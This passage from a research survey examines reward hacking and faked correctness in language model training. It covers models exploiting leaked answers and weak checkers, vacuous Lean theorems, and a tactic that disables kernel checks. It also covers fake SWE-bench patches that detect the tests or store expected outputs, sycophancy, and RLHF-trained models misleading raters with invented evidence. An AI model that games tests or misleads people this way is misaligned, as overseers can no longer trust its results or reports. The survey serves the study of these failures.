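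Other evidence on difficulty is mixed. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 programming tasks and found that more of the models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks. *Breaking Bad* (2026) studied three models and measured internal signals that track how badly a task is going. These signals rose before a model cheated, but no fixed level triggered cheating.

In *BAITBENCH* (2026), however, models cheated least on a classification task whose data contained nothing to learn. The judges flagged 16.3% of its solutions, compared with 82.5% in the group of tasks flagged most often. Honest work could hardly have succeeded on the classification task, but the groups also differed in the shortcuts they offered. Models in *Countdown-Code* (2026) likewise cheated less often on a harder set of programming problems, probably because cheating successfully was also harder. If a harder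 task makes both honest work and cheating more difficult, cheating need not become easier relative to honest work.

### How much reasoning a reward takes

Most of these studies use difficulty as a proxy for the effort of being right and don't measure the effort that goes into an individual answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more direct measure, TRACE, based on the idea that a cheating model could have earned its reward long before the end of its written reasoning.

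The method cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer immediately, and records the average reward of those early answers. If $R(x)$ is the average reward after a fraction $x$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve:

$$\text{TRACE score} = \int_0^1 R(x)\,dx$$

In an invented example, a model that solves a problem honestly might earn average rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of its reasoning. Joining these points with straight lines and taking the area underneath gives a score of 0.30. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.6 before any reasoning and 1 from the first quarter onwards, for a score of 0.95. Wang and colleagues flag an answer as cheating if its score is higher than the model's average score before training.

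Researchers tested this by training models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one maths task, the right answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. The models often wrote reasoning that looked sound. One worked through a problem, reached a different result, then "corrected" it to match the leaked answer.

The researchers compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. They scored both with F1, which is 1 if a method catches every cheat and raises no false alarms. When a three-billion-parameter model had access to a leaked answer in maths, TRACE scored close to 1, while the larger model levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. TRACE also worked when only part of the training data contained a loophole.

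Wang and colleagues also report that TRACE can help find unknown loopholes. They sorted answers into two groups by score and asked a language model what distinguished the groups, and it identified the leaked problem numbers. But they had already told the model in the prompt that cheating cases typically have hints at the start of the question. The demonstration is therefore little evidence of how well the method would find a loophole that nobody suspected.

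TRACE compares the effort a reward needs with the length of the reasoning that the model wrote, which may differ from the effort of an honest solution. This causes several failures:

- A model that keeps writing after it has solved an easy problem gets a high score without cheating.
- If a model can guess the answer, as with multiple-choice questions, its written reasoning may reveal little about how it got there.
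- One small model learned to cheat on programming problems without writing any reasoning, which left nothing to cut off.
- If the model already cheats before training, the threshold is too high and some cheating goes unnoticed.

The score would probably become less reliable if it were used as part of the reward. Wang and colleagues expect that models would learn to cheat in ways that show up only at the end of the reasoning, though they did not test this.

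Cheating does not always save effort, either. With the checker that accepted negative numbers, some models worked through the whole problem and then put a minus sign in front of the result. TRACE still detected them because it measures how soon a model can earn the reward, not how much work it does, and their early answers were negative too.

The researchers also made the leaked answer harder to use by replacing it with up to three steps of arithmetic, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. A seven-billion-parameter model learned to use the plain answer within a few training steps and took longer with each added step of arithmetic, but it eventually earned nearly the full reward in every version. Even three steps of arithmetic were probably much easier than the maths problems themselves, so the experiment does not show what would happen if cheating took as much work as solving the problem.

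## Proofs and tested code

Developers can score formal proofs and computer programs without asking for anyone's opinion, even though both are complex answers. Faking fails on formal proofs, with one important exception. Whether it fails on code depends on the tests, which can try a program on only some of its inputs, although people often group code with proofs as a task on which faking fails.

### What a proof checker certifies

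Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Authors can leave routine steps to tactics, small programs that fill in missing parts of a proof. Lean's kernel, a separate program at its core, checks every step of the finished proof against the rules of logic, so a faulty tactic normally does no harm. A wrong proof of the formal statement will not pass, however much effort goes into it.

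However, the kernel only checks the proof against the formal statement. Someone translated that statement from ordinary mathematics, and the kernel can't check whether the translation matches what they meant.

Take a problem about repeating sequences, such as 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on. A number is a period of a sequence if shifting the sequence by that many places leaves it unchanged, so this sequence has the periods 3, 6, 9 and so on. Suppose the problem is about the smallest period, $N$. The author writes that $N$ is positive, that it is a period, and that no natural number below it is a period:

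```
theorem period_is_seven (W : Nat → Nat) (N : Nat) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hp : ∀ i, W (i + N) = W i)
    (h : ∀ M < N, ¬ (∀ i, W (i + M) = W i)) : N = 7 :=
  (h 0 hN (fun _ => rfl)).elim
```

The last line is a complete proof that every smallest period is 7. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and shifting a sequence by 0 places never changes it, so 0 is a period of every sequence. Since 0 is also below $N$, no sequence can meet the third condition. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the kernel accepts the theorem and would also accept one with 8 in place of 7. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuously true. The sequence above, whose smallest period is 3, is not a counterexample, because it doesn't meet the formal conditions either. If the third condition were "no positive number below $N$", the claim about 7 would have no proof.

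Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found an impossible condition of this kind in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems. They wrote programs that search for defects and ran them on five widely used benchmarks of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems across all 13 versions. The search produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them with a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong, such as a counterexample to the statement. Most of the other findings were warnings about arithmetic. In Lean, 2 divided by 0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

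Neither figure is an error rate, because many warnings are harmless and the same problem can appear in several versions. More than half of the certified defects (208) came from one benchmark, ProverBench, mostly because its files declared facts as axioms, which a model can cite without proving them. The other four benchmarks had 190 among almost 10,000 problems. These programs can't detect a sensible statement that differs from the original problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to look for such mismatches in 92 problems whose errors were already known. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were right. Deciding whether a formal statement means what it should therefore still takes judgement, even when the proof can be checked without it.

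Defects in a problem's statement can make it easier or harder to solve. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified defects that made them unprovable. Two proving models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, ProofNet, some statements were weaker than the original problems, and correcting them lowered the models' scores.

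In training, an unprovable statement mainly wastes attempts, because every answer fails and GRPO gets no training signal. A vacuous statement, whose conditions contradict each other, lets a trivial proof earn reward. A policy may learn to look for contradictory conditions first, but the kernel would still reject a false proof of a sound statement. The harm is probably smaller than with a judge that is easily fooled, where the same trick can pass on every question.

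A suspiciously easy proof can also reveal that a problem was formalized incorrectly. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle, a proving system from the company Harmonic, found a trivial solution to a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in an online database. Until then, nobody had noticed that the formal version was weaker than Erdős had intended.

The software around the kernel can fail too. In older versions of Lean, a bug in one tactic let a proof appear successful although the kernel had never checked it in the normal way. At least three proofs that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's developers had counted as successes relied on this bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it, and a separate tool can now recheck proofs under stricter rules.

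### Theorems that AI has proved in Lean

In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Problem 728 from the same database. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature. The wording on the website was vague, so people first had to work out which version Erdős had intended. Once they had agreed on the statement, nobody had to trust the AI or search its argument for mistakes, because the kernel had checked the proof.

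The kernel also doesn't check whether a theorem is important. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts problem 728 among the minor open problems that were solved with known methods. Harder results followed quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI published its Astra model's results on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs for all ten.

*OEIS Open* (2026) tested AI agents on 492 open conjectures that a program had translated into Lean. With $50 per conjecture, the agents resolved 147, or about $167 for each one resolved. With $200 per conjecture, the best current models would resolve an estimated 216, or about $456 for each. A right answer costs more as the easier conjectures run out, but agents can't save money by submitting a false proof, because Lean's kernel rejects it at any budget. The only shortcut is to find a conjecture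 that the program translated badly.

### Convincing proofs in ordinary language

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, and their readers look for mistakes. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five small conjectures from their own field, combinatorial optimisation, with one or two relevant papers for each. They had expected a strong student to solve all five within a day. GPT-5 got three nearly right, and in one of these it proved a different result that refuted the conjecture they had in mind. Its other two proofs were wrong, but they looked plausible and even convincing until a detailed check revealed deep flaws.

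GPT-5 produced its first proof, one of the nearly correct ones, in less than three minutes. Feldman and Karbasi found checking so laborious that they tested only one model on five conjectures. Producing a proof here took far less effort than checking it, the reverse of the pattern in NP problems.

GPT-5 is an old model, and newer ones can prove much harder results, but their errors are not necessarily easier to find. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker with no reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model producing them got stronger.

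Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, provide larger numbers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on the 700 Erdős problems that the database still listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary language, checks it and revises it. It returned 212 answers that had passed its own check. Mathematicians found 12 of them too ambiguous to grade and reached a verdict on the other 200:

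| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

More than two thirds of the answers that Aletheia's checker accepted were wrong, but the checker could still have rejected most wrong proofs. Most of the problems were probably too hard for Aletheia, so even a fairly low false positive rate could make most of the accepted answers wrong. Revising an answer until it passes also selects for mistakes that the checker misses.

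Aletheia had not received the website's definitions, so in the 50 technically correct answers it often gave a technical term a different valid meaning, which could make the problem trivial. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied a flawed statement from one of Erdős's papers.

Lean would have helped only with the 137 flawed proofs. If someone had translated the misread statements into Lean, the kernel would have accepted correct proofs of them. Feng and colleagues also give a practical reason for not relying on Lean: only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in it, so a model has far fewer known results to build on. Requiring a formal proof therefore makes it harder to be right as well as harder to fake being right.

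Even the 13 remaining answers needed more checking. Eight matched solutions already in the literature, and the other five seemed new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, which appeared later in the year, counts only four. Feng and colleagues spent the most time finding earlier solutions and deciding whether an answer addressed the intended problem, neither of which is part of checking whether a proof is valid.

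### Why a wrong program can pass

A program has to work on every input it might receive, but tests run it on only a few. Suppose a developer wants a program that gives the number of days in February for any year. In our calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, but century years such as 2100 must also be divisible by 400. The developer tests the program on 2023, 2024 and 2025.

One wrong program forgets about century years. Another contains no rule at all, and returns 29 for 2024 and 28 for every other year. Both pass. The table shows what happens if the developer adds the year 2100, or instead draws 100 years at random after the program is finished:

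| Program | Three original tests | Original tests and 2100 | 100 random years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule | passes | passes | passes |
| "Divisible by 4" | passes | fails | passes 47% of the time |
| 29 for 2024, otherwise 28 | passes | passes | almost never passes |

If a program is wrong on a share $e$ of all inputs, the chance that it passes $k$ random tests is

$$\Pr[\text{pass}] = (1-e)^k$$

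The "divisible by 4" rule for leap years is wrong in only 3 years out of 400, so it has a good chance of passing 100 tests. Unlike the records in Micali's proof system, ordinary programs have no redundancy that spreads an error over many places, and a serious bug may affect only one input in a million.

Test suites also usually stay the same throughout training, whereas Micali's verifier picks new places to check in each record. If the policy knows or can guess the tests, it can write a program that stores the expected outputs and passes every test, however many there are. Adding tests therefore helps more against accidental bugs than against programs written to pass the tests.

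Tests can also reject correct programs. Many benchmarks take their tests from real software projects, where a developer wrote them to check one change. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* explains that such tests may be too strict for other valid solutions. A study by Shreshth Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks, which found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions.

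### Patches that pass without fixing the bug

That study, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), measured how often tests accept wrong programs. Rajan used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. In each task, a model has to write a patch, a set of changes to the existing code. Rajan instead asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and showed it the relevant tests and the first 30 lines of the real fix.

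The attack seemed to succeed on 14 tasks, or 28.6%, the figure in the first version of the study (28.5% in Gupta and Joshi's survey). Rajan then compared the passing patches with the real fixes. On three of the tasks, the only passing patches were the real fix, so the corrected rate is 22.4%. One of the remaining patches detected which test functions were running and skipped the fix only for those.

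The rate depends on the attacker and on what counts as wrong, because a patch may behave differently from the real fix and still be a valid solution. The last column includes only tasks where the difference appeared on an input that the bug report described.

| Attacker | Passing patch differs from the real fix | Differs on an input in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
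| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last row is closest to training, where a policy doesn't normally see the fix. There, 31% of the passing patches were the real fix, even though Rajan had asked for a fake. Sonnet 5.5 may have remembered some fixes from its training data. But Rajan also points out that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes is often the fix itself. In those cases, even a model that is trying to cheat can earn the reward most easily by writing the correct fix.

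Careful repairs reduce the problem but do not remove it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) calls a task valid if every solution that meets the instruction passes and every other solution fails. Its automated audit flagged 387 of the 731 original tasks for revision. According to Rajan, the whole repair took 404 engineer-hours, and an attack on a sample of 100 repaired tasks still succeeded on 23. One passing patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but consisted of a table with the 16 queries that the tests used.

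Rajan examined what models submit when nobody asks them to cheat, using the data behind SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on solutions that passed the tests. Among 873 of these solutions, 19.4% behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the task. A language model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. In other reviews, the share ranged from 6.4% to 10.5%. In a newer training set from the chip company NVIDIA, 2.3% of the sampled solutions were wrong.

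Rajan confirmed only 12 wrong patches (0.9%) among 1,344 that had passed on the public leaderboard of DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, but the audits covered different models and attempts. Rajan also counted a patch as wrong only if it behaved differently on a stated requirement and three model reviews then agreed. The true share could therefore be well above 0.9%, but these audits don't show how far above.

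It is also hard to tell from scores alone whether models benefit from weak tests. Models' solve rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of this difference seems to arise because the exploitable tasks are easier to pass in any way, including honestly. When Rajan combined three attacks and compared only tasks that the attacker could pass at all, a smaller difference remained.

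### Why leaky tests did little harm

The audits do not show what happens to a model that trains on weak tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, from July 2026, tested this in a preregistered experiment, with the main predictions and criteria recorded before the results existed. The experiment used GRPO to train a small coding model on 250 short Python tasks. Its two versions differed only in whether the reward came from the original tests, about three per task, or from a separate set of about 105 per task. Each version ran five times, for 400 steps each time.

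Training with the original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward, but the model scored only 0.20 points lower on 292 new tasks, and the statistical analysis indicated that a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set of tests also barely changed, from 14.5% at the start to 15.2% at the end, which is well within the noise.

A review of all 2,821 of these programs found that 47.6% contained a genuine error, so the original tests had rewarded more than 1,300 faulty programs. The others failed for other reasons, such as a mistake in the larger set of tests.

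One of several likely reasons the bugs didn't spread is that GRPO didn't favour wrong programs over right ones when both passed in the same group. This fits the nearly constant share of wrong programs.

Some groups did favour wrong programs, since in about 12% of the groups where any program passed, every program that passed was a false positive. But these programs did not share a trick that could spread from one task to another. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with genuine bugs were different. They looked like honest attempts, and a search for typical signs of cheating found none. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, too, wrong answers mostly disappeared when each problem had its own wrong answer.

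When models attempted the same tasks before training, most of the wrong programs that passed the original tests already had the same characteristic errors. Training with those tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making and didn't teach it new ones. This also made the false positives predictable. The researchers sampled 16 programs per task before training and measured how many of the passing ones failed the larger set of tests. The result closely tracked which tasks would later reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Like exposure, this measure depends on both what the starting policy writes and what the checker accepts.

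The experiment is less reassuring about larger training runs. On new tasks from the same collection, training improved the model by only about two to three points under either set of tests, so there was little improvement for the leaks to reduce. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps for two other small models and found no growth in false positives, but it could easily have missed a moderate increase in one of them.

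The result also doesn't apply to tests where one trick works everywhere, such as using stored outputs, which came to dominate in Deng and colleagues' programming experiment. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that on a benchmark of coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, more capable models generally exploit the tests more, though Claude models are an exception.

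### Code that passes and code that people would use

A program can pass every test, do what the user asked and still be code that no developer would want to keep. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how often this happens. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by AI models as if deciding whether to merge them, or add them to the project's official code. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch.

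Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automated tests. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

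Many of these rejections have little to do with faking. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so the tests had accepted wrong answers. They rejected others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench's tests don't measure concision or adherence to conventions, so training only on tests doesn't reward a policy for either. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder similarly earns a bonus for speed and nothing for care.

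However, the unmeasured qualities sometimes improved in newer models. METR found that the main difference between Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the earlier Claude 4 Opus was Sonnet's better code quality. Presumably either its developers had trained it on more than passing tests, or learning to write working code had also improved the other qualities.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers can usually revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code. The study also covered only three projects, and its newest model came out in 2025.

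Newer benchmarks try to include the maintainers' standards in the score. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote the benchmark's tasks based on projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grade depends on hidden tests and on the maintainers' rubric, which covers correct behaviour, damage to other features, style and the project's conventions. In Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score on version 2.0, at 49.1%.

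A low score on such a benchmark suggests that its standard is hard to meet, but the standard may still be easy to fake. Someone or something has to decide whether a patch follows a project's conventions, and a policy trained on those decisions might learn to exploit mistakes in them. Adding a rubric covers more of what people want from code, but the checker that applies it may be easier to fool than a test.

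### How far faking fails

Faking a formal proof fails if the formal statement matches the intended claim and nothing bypasses the proof checker's kernel. A developer can check both conditions before training, and those checks then apply to every attempt to prove that statement, whereas each proof in ordinary language needs a new check.

Neither condition holds automatically. Rajan attacked 62 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.1 and succeeded only twice. One success was a Lean proof that used a custom tactic to switch off part of the kernel's check. Letting a program write the formal statement also weakens the guarantee. Gupta and Joshi mention a system that translates answers into Lean before trying to prove them. Although the kernel checks the proofs, only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right.

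Tests stop only some faked code, and how much they stop probably depends on the size of the task. If a fix is a few lines long, writing it may be easier than finding a wrong patch that passes the tests. A large program takes much more work to get right, and its tests cover a smaller part of what it can do. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites a consistent result from a study of coding agents on long tasks, in which the verification gap (roughly the difference between apparent and real success) grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code.

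A failed attack is weak evidence that tests are safe. Rajan had an AI agent attack 61 tasks with automatic graders for scientific results, such as fitted measurements or reconstructed maps, and the agent fooled none of the graders. Rajan then damaged correct results for 40 of the tasks in simple ways, such as scaling or shuffling the numbers. Five graders accepted results that were clearly wrong. One gave full reward to a table with "not a number" in place of the requested locations, because it checked only the number of rows and the smallest value.

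## Advice and answers judged by people

People ask chatbots about symptoms, quarrels and careers, and no proof checker or test suite can grade the answers. Developers instead collect people's opinions of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those opinions and grade new answers. Training a policy on the reward model's scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The difficulty of faking then depends on what it takes to make a bad answer look good to a person, or to a model that predicts a person's opinion.

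### Why bad advice is hard to notice

The pharmacist asked about becoming a teacher because they didn't know things like what new teachers earn, how many of them quit and how schools treat older trainees. Without that knowledge, a reader can check little more than whether the answer is clear, polite and on topic.

Waiting for the result provides only weak evidence of whether career advice was good. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of people who get good advice are content five years later, compared with 50% of those who get bad advice, because health, family and luck matter more than the advice. If the pharmacist initially thought the advice was equally likely to be good or bad, and is content after five years, the chance that it was good rises only from 50% to 55%. To tell the two kinds of advice apart by the usual statistical standards, a developer would have to follow nearly 400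 recipients of each.

As with other credence goods, the pharmacist also never sees how the option they didn't take would have turned out. Experiments that give people different advice at random get around this problem on average, because each group's outcomes are roughly what the other group's would have been with the same advice. But these experiments can't show whether the advice given to one person was good, and five years is too long to wait for their results during a training run.

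### Agreement and other cues

Readers therefore go by what they can see in the answer, and the cue with the best evidence behind it is whether the answer agrees with them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from a Reddit forum whose users had judged the asker to be in the wrong, then read a reply that took either the asker's side or the forum's. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people rated each item on a seven-point scale after agreeable replies than after disapproving ones.

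| Rating | Imagined quarrel (804 people) | Imagined quarrel (801 people) | Own quarrel (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I am willing to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| I would ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

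Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the disapproving chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. A candid adviser would sometimes agree and would seldom be so harsh, so the experiments did not quite compare flattery with candour. Nobody knew who had been at fault in the participants' own quarrels, so some of the agreeable replies may have been right. The experiments also included no neutral replies, and the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as approval.

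Training can pick up a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale. A reward model learns from many people's opinions, and GRPO compares answers to the same question, so even a slight preference for agreement, if consistent, makes agreeable answers more likely. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 forum posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. A policy like this doesn't have to search for agreeable wrong verdicts, because by the forum's standard it already gives them in about half its attempts. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

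A friendly tone had no clear effect on the quality ratings, but participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher when they thought a person had written them. Replies labelled as AI-written still changed their view of the quarrel just as much, so people can apparently be swayed by agreement from a source they trust less.

The evidence on confidence and length is less precise. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, notes that AI answers to medical questions tended to be longer than doctors', and that people often judged them more complete or helpful. Longer answers may contain more useful information, so this preference is not necessarily a mistake.

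In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not distinguish AI answers from doctors' answers. They rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' for validity, trustworthiness and completeness; the inaccurate answers scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures, so accuracy may have had some effect on the ratings.

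In *But it sounded confident*, participants largely agreed with one another about accurate medical advice from a chatbot. Their reactions to inaccurate advice varied, with most people sceptical in some scenarios and many accepting it in others. If a model were trained on ratings from people like these, the damage would probably be greatest on questions where bad advice convinces them, and their average false positive rate wouldn't show which questions those are.

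### Facts that nobody checks during a conversation

A long list of facts also makes an argument look strong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, nine minutes long on average, in which a language model tried to persuade them. A control group had no persuasive conversation. An AI model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers.

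The researchers compared eight persuasion strategies and found that providing many facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

The additional claims were often false. Under the fact-heavy strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. It made fewer than 10 under the other strategies, one of which had an accuracy of 78%.

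False claims did not persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of false claims also made no detectable difference to persuasion after the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Participants presumably couldn't tell true claims from false ones during the conversation, so both worked equally well. A model that runs out of relevant facts can therefore keep persuading people with invented claims, which take no knowledge to produce.

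Hackenburg and colleagues also tested a checker that rewards persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. With open models, this selection made conversations 2.32 points more persuasive and added 1.15 claims to each, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points. Selection didn't change the chatbots, so the replies were all ones they would already write. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model might lower accuracy further, because it would train the chatbots to write the selected kinds of reply more often, and the reward model would then select from those.

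Fine-tuning the same open models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations instead raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points and barely changed persuasion. Stronger models probably wrote many of these conversations, so the open models may have learned better facts as well as rhetoric. Training on persuasive text therefore doesn't have to make a model less accurate. In these experiments, accuracy fell when the reward model selected replies for how well they would persuade the listener.

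The drop in accuracy was larger between two commercial versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. Outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed in its training, so they can't say whether people's approval contributed to the drop.

Participants also had little chance of discovering the errors later, because a false claim about immigration or taxes rarely has a visible consequence for the person who believes it. A month after they talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the original change in their opinions remained.

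### An experiment on training for approval

Unlike the studies above, Wen and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train models on people's approval. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models, which are now very old, and measured approval and correctness separately.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models. One predicted people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other predicted which of two chatbot replies users of a public comparison website would prefer.

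In the other task, the model wrote short programs. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people checked programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. Passing those two tests had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts. Passing the full test suite, which counted as being correct, had a lower correlation with human verdicts, at 0.49.

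People then judged answers that the models had given to 250 questions per task before and after training, without knowing which model had written each answer. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

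| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the model's wrong answers had become more convincing. With the second reward, the raters did worse than chance.

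Less effort by the raters doesn't explain this, because they used the full three minutes on the reading questions whichever model had answered, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained model argued more consistently, while the original sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Both models invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable.

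The programs had become harder to read. In one example, the original program passed 58.1% of the full test suite and the later one only 32.6%. The rater noticed the mistake in the original just by reading it. The later program was too tangled to follow, so the rater wrote three tests, and the program passed all three.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a more accurate reward, given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and people accepted wrong answers much less often than after training with the original rewards, so reinforcement learning alone did not make the models misleading. But people's overall approval of the answers rose only slightly or fell. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, and raters often found them unconvincing.

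### The dispute about the missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading task was nearly impossible. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models read), but the training program cut them off after 482. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer had enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could not assess whether an argument was true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

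They then reran the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but again left out part of the passages, accuracy stayed near 50% as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen in their repeat of the original training. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the choice of model or the added reasoning also mattered.

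A version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original authors, who argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts and that withholding the passage imitates raters who have no time to read it. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper presented its setup as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction. But they accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

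Both results make sense given how hard it was for the policy to be right. In the original training, the policy usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it, so training could only reward arguments that sounded good. Once both models could read the passage, the policy could feasibly find the right answer and had something true to argue from. The original experiment is therefore good evidence of what happens when a model can't be right and its checker can't tell, but not of how often that situation arises in commercial training.

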